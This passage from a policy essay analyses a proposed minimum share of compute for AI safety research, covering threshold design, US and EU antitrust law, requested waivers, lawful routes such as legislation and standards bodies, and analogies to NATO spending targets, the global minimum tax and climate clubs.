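A percentage floor is fairer to small firms than a fixed sum, but complying still has fixed costs. If audits and record-keeping cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.05% of a $40 billion compute budget but 5% of a $400 million one. An exemption could spare small firms this cost, though which firms qualify would depend on the threshold. The table applies three possible rules to invented companies.

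| Company | Covered above $500 million revenue | Covered above $1 billion compute spending | Covered if near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader, $40 billion compute, $30 billion revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New frontier lab, $4 billion compute, no revenue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Very efficient frontier lab, $600 million compute, $100 million revenue | No | No | Yes |
| Retailer with older models, $300 million compute, $20 billion revenue | Yes | No | No |
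| Start-up with small models, $50 million compute, $20 million revenue | No | No | No |

A rule based on revenue works badly because it covers a retailer whose models pose little new danger and exempts a frontier lab that has $4 billion of compute but nothing to sell yet. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a revenue threshold, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A rule based on compute covers the new frontier lab but misses a very efficient one, and it would miss more as training methods improved.

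A capability rule classifies all five correctly, and Amodei's proposed legislation would also apply only to developers at or near the frontier. But someone has to test the models and decide how close to the frontier a developer must be for the rule to apply. If the club's members decided, they could set the threshold just below their closest challenger.

Any threshold also gives firms a reason to stay just under it. Under a 25% safety share with an exemption below $1 billion of compute, a developer that grew from $990 million to $1.01 billion would go from owing nothing to owing about $250 million of safety research. If the share applied only to compute above $1 billion, that developer would owe $2.5 million. A developer with $4 billion would owe $750 million instead of $1 billion, and one with $40 billion would owe $9.75 billion instead of $10 billion. A small firm's obligations would then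 increase gradually as it grew, but firms in the middle would do somewhat less safety research.

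## Whether competition law allows it

Competition law exists partly to stop large firms from agreeing on rules that shut out smaller ones, and it restricts agreements among competitors even when their intentions are good. A court would give much more weight to what developers agreed to do than to why they agreed, so two agreements with the same aim can differ in whether they are lawful or criminal.

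### One aim in four legal forms

Suppose five developers want their industry to do more safety research. They could agree on a minimum price for their services, to protect the margins that fund research, or on a minimum price they will pay for compute, to make large training runs more expensive. They could agree that each will devote at least 20% of its compute to safety. Or each could publish its spending without any agreement and hope the others try to match it.

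In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways. Under the per se rule, a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing and limits on output, are illegal whatever their purpose. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

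| What the developers do | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a minimum service price | Per se rule | Illegal, and possibly a crime |
| Agree on a minimum price to pay for compute | Per se rule | Illegal, although the members pay more |
| Agree on a 20% safety share | Probably the rule of reason | Unsettled |
| Publish their spending separately | None, because there is no agreement | Lawful, unless it is part of an understanding |

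An agreement on a minimum service price is price fixing even if every firm remains free to charge more. The developers could not defend it by proving that they spent the extra money on safety research, because under the per se rule a court does not consider justifications. The Justice Department can prosecute price fixing as a felony, with up to ten years in prison for the people responsible. Customers can also sue for three times what they lost.

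An agreement on what to pay for compute may still be illegal, although it looks less harmful because it costs its own members money. Holland & Knight trace the modern per se categories to *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), a case about buying. Large oil companies had bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to stop the market price from falling. The Supreme Court held that any agreement to raise, lower or stabilise prices was illegal, even if it was meant to end ruinous competition. A compute price floor would also raise prices, and Google would profit because it sells compute as well as using it.

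The oil companies also argued that federal officials had known about the purchases. The Court replied that only Congress could grant immunity, so officials could not do so by tacitly approving a scheme. The White House Accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they used their meetings to agree on prices.

### Engineers who defended a bidding ban on safety grounds

The argument for a service price floor closely resembles one that the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The code set no minimum fee, but it prevented clients from comparing prices. The Society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to offer low prices and then spend too little time on their designs, leaving the public with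 dangerous buildings.

The Court accepted that competition might sometimes have bad results. But it held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a defendant could not ask a judge to reverse that choice for one industry. As Felstead recounts, the Court called the Society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

This reasoning also limits what firms can argue under the rule of reason. A developer could argue that an agreement benefits competition by giving customers more reliable products or making new research possible, but not simply that competition makes AI dangerous.

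Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not party to any sale. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because a badly designed bridge also endangers people who did not hire the engineer. The size of the possible disaster is a real difference, but a judge could still conclude that it is a reason for Congress to act.

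### The case for a safety share

An agreement on a safety share leaves each firm free to set its own prices, choose its customers and release models when it likes. Judges also tend to reserve the per se rule for kinds of agreement they have seen often enough to know are harmful, and they have little experience with this kind. Holland & Knight say a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each firm setting its own timetable, much more favourably than a promise to slow down together. A safety share falls between the two because each firm spends the money in its own laboratory.

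Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition. A plaintiff could argue this from the earlier example, in which a developer uses 50 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. Raising safety's share to 20% requires 15 more units. If they come from customers, the compute that serves customers falls by a third. On the earlier estimate that a 1% price rise cuts sales by 1.1%, the price would have to rise by about 45% to match demand to the smaller supply. If the units come from capability research, that research slows by about 16%, on Gan's assumption about compute and pace. The plaintiff would call the reduced supply to customers a limit on output and the slower research a limit on innovation.

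The developers would then have to show a benefit to competition. Their best argument is probably that safety research helps rivals who did not pay for it, so firms acting alone do too little of it. American courts have sometimes accepted agreements that stop firms from free-riding on one another's investments, though usually when the firms were running a business together. The plaintiff could answer that a less restrictive agreement, such as a joint laboratory, would work as well.

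The developers would face a conflict in making this defence. In Gan's racing model, a safety minimum reduces the danger much more when it also slows capability research. But slower research is also the main harm that a plaintiff would try to prove, so evidence that the agreement reduces risk by slowing the race would help the plaintiff. The legally safest version would have a low minimum, no limit on research and no minimum for customers, but it would also do the least about racing. If firms privately agreed to the AI Futures Project's two minimums, which leave little room for capability research, a court could easily treat them as an output restriction and apply the per se rule.

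Provisions for enforcing the agreement add to the legal risk. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defecting that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The same applies to deposits and arbitration in a spending floor agreement. He considers it more defensible for each firm to contract separately with a shared auditor, but the firms' obligations would still depend on one another.

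The National Football League's spending minimum is a poor precedent, although its teams also compete. The minimum is part of a labour agreement with the players' union, and American courts exempt such agreements from antitrust law to protect collective bargaining. AI developers have no equivalent union to bargain with.

### Publishing figures without an agreement

Section 1 does not apply to a firm that acts alone. Anthropic could lawfully publish its 6% figure, and OpenAI could lawfully read it and decide to spend 7%. The hard part is showing later that each firm decided for itself.

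On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow down, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably. The subscribers say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

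The plaintiffs in such a case have to allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible, not just parallel behaviour. Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. But Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also alleges the coordination began months earlier, and that it cites the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The plaintiffs cite this statement even though it called on the government to act.

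Exchanging private data is riskier than making public statements. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in July revived a suit against Atlantic City casinos. The casinos had allegedly fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into shared software that recommended room rates. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas the year before, so the law is uncertain. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists training investment, release timing and the pace of innovation among the subjects that bring AI developers close to anticompetitive conduct.

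A developer that wanted to publish its safety spending could reduce the legal risk by reporting past figures, in percentages, to everyone at once. Privately telling rivals how it planned to divide its compute next quarter would be much riskier. A public promise to spend 20% on safety if four named rivals did too would also be much riskier, because it reads like an offer they could accept. A lawyer would probably advise the firm to make the promise vaguer, but then rivals could no longer tell how to meet the condition.

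### How carmakers limited pollution control

Two cases involving carmakers show how cooperation on a public benefit can reduce that benefit. In both cases, the authorities accused the firms of making sure that none of them cleaned up exhaust much better than the others.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association | Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen, with its brands Audi and Porsche |
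| Accusation | Conspiring from 1953 to delay the development and installation of pollution-control equipment | Agreeing between 2009 and 2014 not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum |
| Outcome | A court-approved settlement in 1969, without a trial or an admission of guilt | Fines of about €875 million in 2021, after the firms admitted taking part |

The American carmakers had agreed to share their pollution-control patents without charging royalties, and the Justice Department saw this as part of a plan to remove the reward for inventing something first. The AI Futures Project's rule that firms must publish their safety research could have a similar effect on any firm that hoped to profit from safer products. The rule would matter less for research that nobody expects to sell.

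The European case concerned AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The carmakers agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, although they had the technology to clean the exhaust better. Daimler revealed the cartel and avoided a fine. This was the first cartel the European Commission had punished for restricting technical development alone, without fixing prices or sharing markets. The Commission also told the firms which kinds of cooperation were acceptable, including agreeing on a standard shape for the filler neck and on quality standards for the liquid.

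A safety floor differs from the carmakers' agreement because its members promise to do more rather than less. But members can come to treat the minimum as a maximum. If three developers spent 6%, 12% and 25% of their compute on safety, and all three then settled at an agreed 20%, the most careful firm would have cut its spending. An agreement should therefore state that members may exceed the minimum and may advertise that they do.

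Even firms that promise to do more may face an investigation. In 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted emission limits from California that were stricter than those the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into them and closed it without charges in 2020. Each company had dealt with a state government, which put it in a stronger position than firms that dealt only with one another.

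### Whether EU law is more generous

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development, or investment". Unlike the Sherman Act, it contains an explicit exception, Article 101(3), which allows such an agreement if the firms prove that it meets four conditions.

| Condition | The case for a 20% safety share | The main difficulty |
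|---|---|---|
| It improves products or promotes technical or economic progress | Research makes AI systems safer | The firms need evidence that the research works |
| Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit | Users suffer fewer failures and face less risk of disaster | Prices may rise, and most of the people protected are not customers |
| Its restrictions are indispensable | A firm that spends alone falls behind | A lower share or a joint laboratory might be enough |
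| It leaves substantial competition | Firms still compete on price and quality | Every leading developer may be a member |

Neither price floor would likely pass the third condition, because the firms could commit to safety research directly without fixing prices.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements. They define sustainability broadly, covering human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare as well as the environment, but they don't mention AI safety. Preventing AI systems from attacking infrastructure or from helping someone make a biological weapon could arguably fit the definition. Training a model to give more accurate answers, however, would be ordinary product improvement.

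If AI safety does fit, a common standard is unlikely to break the law when it meets six conditions. All interested competitors must be able to take part in setting it, and firms that stay out must remain free to ignore it. Members must be able to go beyond it. They may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires, and outsiders must have fair access to the result. Finally, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participating firms' combined market share must not exceed 20%.

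A club of leading developers would almost certainly exceed 20% of the market, so whether its agreement qualified would depend on the effect on prices. In the example above, a 20% safety share funded entirely by customers implied a price rise of about 45%, which is clearly significant. Raising the share from 5% to 6% would imply a price rise of only about 2%. A modest floor could therefore qualify even if a strict one would not. Firms that don't meet these conditions can still rely on Article 101(3).

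The guidelines also let firms count benefits to society at large if there is substantial overlap between the people who benefit and the customers in the affected market. AI safety fits this condition well, since a catastrophe would harm customers along with everyone else. But the firms would have to show that the benefits were real and large enough to compensate those customers, and Gan's illustrative probabilities would not be enough to show that.

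A safety share therefore has a better chance under EU law than under American law. This is of limited use to US-based developers, since an agreement among them would have to satisfy both.

### What the research-cooperation act covers

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended, favours joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual losses rather than the usual triple damages. The winning side can sometimes recover its legal fees, which discourages weak claims.

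The limit on damages could greatly reduce what the firms owe. Suppose a court found that an agreement had cost 10 million subscribers $2 each a month for a year. Their losses would be $240 million, which would ordinarily be tripled to $720 million. Under the NCRPA, the firms would owe only the $240 million plus interest.

Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act's definition of a joint venture includes theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Several developers could therefore set up a shared safety laboratory, give it compute and test one another's models there.

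The Act does not protect agreements that restrict output, or exchanges of cost and price information that the venture does not reasonably need. It also does not protect most agreements that restrict or require members' research outside the venture. This last exclusion is a serious obstacle to a safety share, because a rule that each firm must use 20% of its own compute for safety would require research outside any joint venture.

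Developers could try to avoid this by contributing compute to the shared laboratory. An independent auditor could calculate what percentage of its compute each firm contributes without revealing the firm's total compute to its rivals. But a firm would be reluctant to run experiments on its newest models there, and contributions large enough to slow everyone's capability research could still look like a disguised output restriction.

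Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow output restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, under a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. A spending floor would also need an exception to the rule on outside research.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and said officials would not have to take part. Supporters of some form of protection argue that legal uncertainty discourages even lawful cooperation. A developer's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, tripled damages and suits by state attorneys general, who can act regardless of what federal officials decide. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public, possibly because sharing unreleased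 ones seemed legally risky.

Others think current law is sufficient. Lehane of OpenAI said the company needed no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays Bloomberg's report, those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow development. His view is therefore weak evidence on whether OpenAI could agree to a spending floor.

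Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, likewise argued that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who has been running the division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that weighing lost competition against safety might itself conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision.

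The harshest critics think a cartel is forming. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model is allowed to pass it.

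Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different kinds of conduct. Even the scope of the request is disputed, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes it as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Few people object to developers warning one another about a new cyberattack, and few think developers could safely agree to delay their next models. A safety share falls between these two cases, so the claim that current law suffices is least convincing there. But the fear of a cartel is also reasonable, because a waiver for "safety spending" would let the largest firms discuss how they divide their most important resource. Limiting the waiver to a public minimum approved by officials would reduce that danger.

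### The position in December 2026

Developers have lacked general guidance on such agreements since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. They were still working on one in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have issued it by early December.

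Restoring the old text would not help the leading developers much. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that the old text created a safety zone for firms with a combined share of no more than 20% of any affected market. The zone did not cover agreements that were illegal per se. ICLE, a research group, has proposed a 25% threshold for joint research, which frontier developers acting together would probably also exceed.

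In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering a statement on AI safety, which could give companies more specific guidance. It could be modeled on the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. According to Mondaq's analysis of AI safety collaboration, this model does not settle questions about output or the pace of development. Firms can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Neither guidance nor a letter binds private plaintiffs, though a court may find either persuasive.

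US Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating over the bill in late November, and it is unclear whether the final version will include the exemption. If it does, the exemption would protect warnings about threats but would not change how the law treats a spending floor.

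### Lawful routes to a floor

Developers that want a binding minimum have four main ways to pursue one without agreeing on it among themselves.

| Route | Who chooses the minimum | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Lawmakers or a regulator | It is slow and may not pass |
| Joint lobbying | Nobody, until a law passes | Firms can't adopt the minimum together while they wait |
| Purchasing conditions | Each customer | They reach only firms that want the contract |
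| Standards body | Its members, unless it only defines the measure | Large firms may use it to exclude rivals |

Legislation is the safest route under competition law because, as Felstead explains, obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. American law, for example, requires health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on care. A law could even set a minimum price, as Scotland's does for alcohol.

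Lawmakers have to keep control of the required safety share, however, especially if a state acts rather than Congress. California once required wine producers to set resale prices and enforced whatever prices they chose. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that this scheme was not immune from antitrust law, because the state neither set the prices nor reviewed whether they were reasonable. A state that enforced whatever safety share the developers picked could have the same problem.

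The leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most capable systems to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Published summaries of the bill do not suggest that it sets a spending minimum. However, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* reports that the strictest duties in the bill as introduced apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Regulators would therefore need to measure much of what a safety share depends on, and Congress could add the share later.

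An early vote looks doubtful. In September, one sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The other, Lori Trahan, was still revising the proposal on 19 November. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, with Democrats in control of both chambers. The revised version would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as its own rules, so a state could try a minimum spending requirement first.

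Developers may lobby for such a law together. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against their trucking rivals, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not bar competitors from jointly asking the government for a law, even if their aim is to harm a rival. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers suing the AI companies say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

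This protection does not cover everything firms do to pressure the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused to take new cases until the city raised their pay. They were free to campaign for higher pay, but the Court held that their joint refusal to work was illegal per se. Developers could likewise publish a joint letter calling for a 20% safety share, but they could not agree to withhold new models until Congress required one.

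A large customer can set conditions without waiting for a general law. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would require certain AI companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts to report their security measures when they bid and recertify them every 90 days. A Pentagon contract could similarly require a safety share. But The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* notes that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of its agreements with AI companies in May, so a Pentagon condition might miss a leading developer. Private customers can also insist on a minimum if each decides separately. If competing banks agreed to boycott any developer below 20%, they would risk the kind of accusation that drove insurers out of their net-zero alliance.

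A standards body, such as the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are reportedly planning, could deal with the measurement problem. It could define a chip-hour of safety research, decide how to count mixed projects and set rules for auditors, without choosing how much any firm should spend. Legislators and customers could then use its definitions to set a minimum.

Members of an AI standards body could still write definitions that suit them. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a standards body might approve a plastic competitor for use in buildings. They recruited 230 people to join the body and vote against approval, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The plastic manufacturer won $3.8 million in damages, before the tripling that antitrust law requires, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as protected lobbying. Start-ups, customers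 and independent researchers would need real votes in an AI standards body to prevent something similar. The NCRPA limits damages against a standards organisation that follows open and balanced procedures, but not against the companies taking part.

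## How agreements among states differ

Governments can agree on a spending floor without facing the antitrust rules that restrain rival firms. The United States and China could set a minimum safety share by treaty, and each could then order its own developers to comply and punish any that refused. But neither country could order the other to comply. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state accepts its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council is responsible for enforcing the court's judgments, and both countries have a veto there.

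| | Agreement among firms | Agreement among states |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bind whom | Each firm binds only itself | Each state can bind all the firms within its borders |
| Legal obstacles | Antitrust law | Approval at home, and limits on what a government may order |
| Enforcement | Courts, arbitrators and deposits | Reputation, trade penalties and retaliation |
| Verification | Auditors inside companies | Inspectors and intelligence agencies, facing governments that may help to hide compute |
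| Exit | On the contract's terms, or by paying damages | Usually after notice, and nobody can force a major power to stay |
| Number of parties | Every leading developer | Possibly two at first |
| Public accountability | Mainly to owners and customers | To voters and legislatures in democracies, and much less elsewhere |

A government can compel a developer to take part if it would otherwise stay out and benefit from its rivals' spending. Whole countries can still free-ride in the same way, but fewer parties have to agree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that limits training and some research rather than setting a spending floor. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the treaty would start with the United States and China, because they lead by a wide margin, and let other countries join later. The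 full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), identifies countries that stay outside and secret state-backed programmes in countries that sign as threats to the treaty.

A state can leave a treaty more easily than the law suggests. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a great power's main reason to comply would be to avoid damaging its reputation. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

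Finke recommends letting states withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He reasons that a country outside the treaty might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites have notice periods that short.

Public accountability can make a treaty more legitimate but less stable. An American president can enter some agreements without the Senate's approval, and a successor can leave them just as easily. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, for example.

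### NATO's defence spending targets

The military alliance NATO has the best-known spending floor among states. Its defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each member should spend at least 2% of its GDP on defence, and its leaders adopted the target in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. The figures below exclude Iceland, which has no armed forces. The first two rows come from CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), and the last from ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026).

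| Year | Members that reached 2% | Members counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 27 |
| 2022 | 7 | 29 |
| 2025 | 28 | 31 |

Nineteen years after the first agreement, Czechia, Slovenia and Albania were still below the minimum. Twelve countries only just met it in 2025, which suggests that many governments treated the minimum as their goal.

The pledge probably explains only a small part of the increase. CSIS reports that spending by European members and Canada rose 33% after inflation between 2014 and 2022, or about 3.6% a year. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it rose 54% in three years, or more than 15% a year. A visible threat seems to have raised spending much more than the target did, though the target may have helped governments agree on how to respond.

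NATO has few ways to punish a member that underspends. In June 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether others met their targets. He may have meant NATO's common funds, to which the United States contributes about $780 million a year, roughly 0.1% of what the European members and Canada spend on defence. Donald Trump has made a much larger threat, that the United States might not defend members that spend too little, according to Business Standard's *Nato Chief Mark Rutte asks allies for credible defence spending plans* (2026). Carrying out that threat would weaken the whole alliance, just as an AI developer that cut its safety research to punish a rival would endanger everyone.

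States that agree on a definition can still dispute what counts. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, said his country reported spending 2.01% of GDP on defence in 2025 but NATO recognised only 1.85%. For 2026, the figures were 2.06% and 1.78%, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO’s 2% defense spending target* (2026). Income Magazine's *Cinci state NATO ar urma să cheltuie peste 3,5% din PIB* (2026) reports that NATO's July table later put Czechia at 2% for 2026.

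Checking the totals also takes time. In March 2026, NATO announced that every member had reported spending at least 2% in 2025. By July, it had replaced spending plans with official spending data, which showed that three members had fallen short. A six-month delay matters little for defence budgets, but it would take up a third of the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's models.

In 2025, NATO's leaders adopted a new target of 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for broader security spending. For 2026, ICDS lists five members above the 3.5% line: Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) expects 17 to reach the 1.5% that year, nine years early. This may reflect the category's loose definition more than the members' spending. The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* criticises NATO for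 naming general purposes, such as protecting infrastructure, without specifying which spending counts. It puts 1.5% of the members' combined GDP at about $825 billion. AI developers could also meet a safety spending share early if it were defined as loosely.

Spain obtained an exemption from the new target, arguing that it could meet NATO's military requirements for less. A developer with unusually efficient safety research could make the same argument against a safety share. The developer might be right, but other members would then ask for exemptions too, and somebody would have to judge each request.

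### How the global minimum tax reaches countries that stay out

The 15% global minimum corporate tax deals with free riders much more effectively than NATO does. More than 130 countries agreed to it in 2021, and it generally covers multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a country taxes such a company's profits at less than 15%, other countries can collect the difference.

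Suppose a company based in country B has a subsidiary in country C and earns $100 million in country A, which taxes that income at 5%. The company owes A $5 million in ordinary tax and another $10 million to whichever country has the first right to collect it.

| Order | Who may collect the extra $10 million | When |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, where the company earned the profit | If A has adopted a top-up tax |
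| Second | B, where the company has its headquarters | If A does not collect it |
| Third | C, where the company also operates | If neither A nor B collects it |

The company pays $15 million in every case, so A's low rate no longer attracts it. If A doesn't collect the $10 million, another country will. Ireland and Switzerland have therefore introduced top-up taxes of their own, and Bermuda, which previously had no corporate income tax, adopted one of 15% for large multinationals.

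The tax has large exceptions. Countries can exempt a return on a company's buildings, equipment and payroll, which lets them keep some tax incentives for real activity. The United States won a much bigger exception. The Trump administration rejected the 2021 deal, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In June 2025, the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt American multinationals from the second and third steps, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted the arrangement in January 2026. American companies still owe the first step's top-up taxes in countries where they operate.

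A safety floor could use this design. If members required a 25% safety share and a developer in a non-member country spent $10 billion on compute, 5% of it on safety, its shortfall would be $2 billion. If the developer made 10% of its sales in member countries, those countries could charge it 10% of the shortfall, or $200 million, and spend the money on safety research. The developer's own government would then have some reason to adopt the floor and keep the money at home.

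This would work far less well for AI than for tax. Company profits appear in audited accounts, but there is no standard way to account for safety spending. A Chinese developer that sells nothing in member countries would owe nothing, and one that gives its models away has no sales to charge. The American exemption also shows that a country with enough power to retaliate can negotiate its way out. The United States and China, the two countries a floor would most need, both have that power.

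### Different minimums for different countries

A common minimum can be too high for some countries and too low for others. In 2021, three International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists, Ian Parry, Simon Black and James Roaf, proposed a carbon price floor with three levels. Advanced economies would charge at least $75 per tonne of carbon dioxide by 2030, higher-income emerging economies such as China $50, and lower-income ones such as India $25. A country could instead use regulations that cut emissions as much as the price would.

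The staff estimated that, on top of existing policies, such a floor among Canada, China, the European Union, India, the United Kingdom and the United States could cut global emissions in 2030 by 23% from their expected level. The proposal starts with these six because they produce most of the world's emissions. It remains a proposal. Differences in national income would not be a natural basis for an AI floor, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it is built in a poorer country.

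Countries with less compute might want a lower safety share because they are catching up. A lower carbon price in India poses little threat to American security, but a lower safety share in China would leave more compute for capability research and could help it catch up with the United States. An American government would probably prefer an equal share, or a higher one for China. The IMF's provision for equivalent regulations is easier to adapt to AI. China could assign safety research to state laboratories, if it preferred, while the United States requires companies to do it, provided that inspectors could compare the results.

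### Tariffs on outsiders

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a different way to get countries to join. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff need not reflect how much carbon went into a product, because it is meant to make staying out expensive.

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and modelled which would join. Without tariffs, no stable club did better than the countries would have done separately. With a carbon price of $25 per tonne or less, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. With a price of $50, a tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible benefit. At $100, few regions joined even with a tariff of 10%, because the cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price while the benefit of avoiding the tariff stays the same.

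The same difficulty would limit a club for AI safety. A 2% tariff on $300 billion of exports costs a country at most $6 billion a year. That might persuade it to accept a modest safety share, but is unlikely to persuade it to give up its chance of leading the world in AI. Nordhaus also wanted trade law to forbid retaliation against the club's tariffs. The United States and China have repeatedly retaliated against each other's tariffs, so the penalty could start a trade war between the two countries that matter most, even if it works on smaller ones.

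### Why one number may be easier to negotiate

Peter Cramton, David MacKay, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argue in *Global Carbon Pricing* (2017) that countries should negotiate one common carbon price rather than a separate emissions target for each. A country negotiating its own target has an incentive to ask for an easy one, but a common price would also apply to every other country, so each gains something by proposing a high one.

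In the earlier example of five firms, a firm that decides only on its own contribution to safety research loses 6 by making it. A firm that votes on whether all five should contribute compares a cost of 10 with a benefit of 20, so it votes yes. If the lowest proposal binds everyone, no firm has to fear being made to contribute more than it proposed.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021), Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels had participants with different costs and benefits negotiate how much to contribute to a shared good. Participants cooperated more when they negotiated one uniform commitment than when each made an individual one, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. A uniform commitment also did better than a package tailored to each participant. This was true whether or not the experimenters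 enforced the agreements, though enforcement helped the uniform commitment most.

The experiment supports negotiating a single safety percentage rather than a list of national research budgets. But its participants were not military rivals, and a country's safety percentage is harder to observe than a contribution in a laboratory experiment. A single percentage also has less of an advantage when only two countries are negotiating, because two national targets are fairly simple. The United States and China might find it harder to agree on what the percentage measures than on the percentage.

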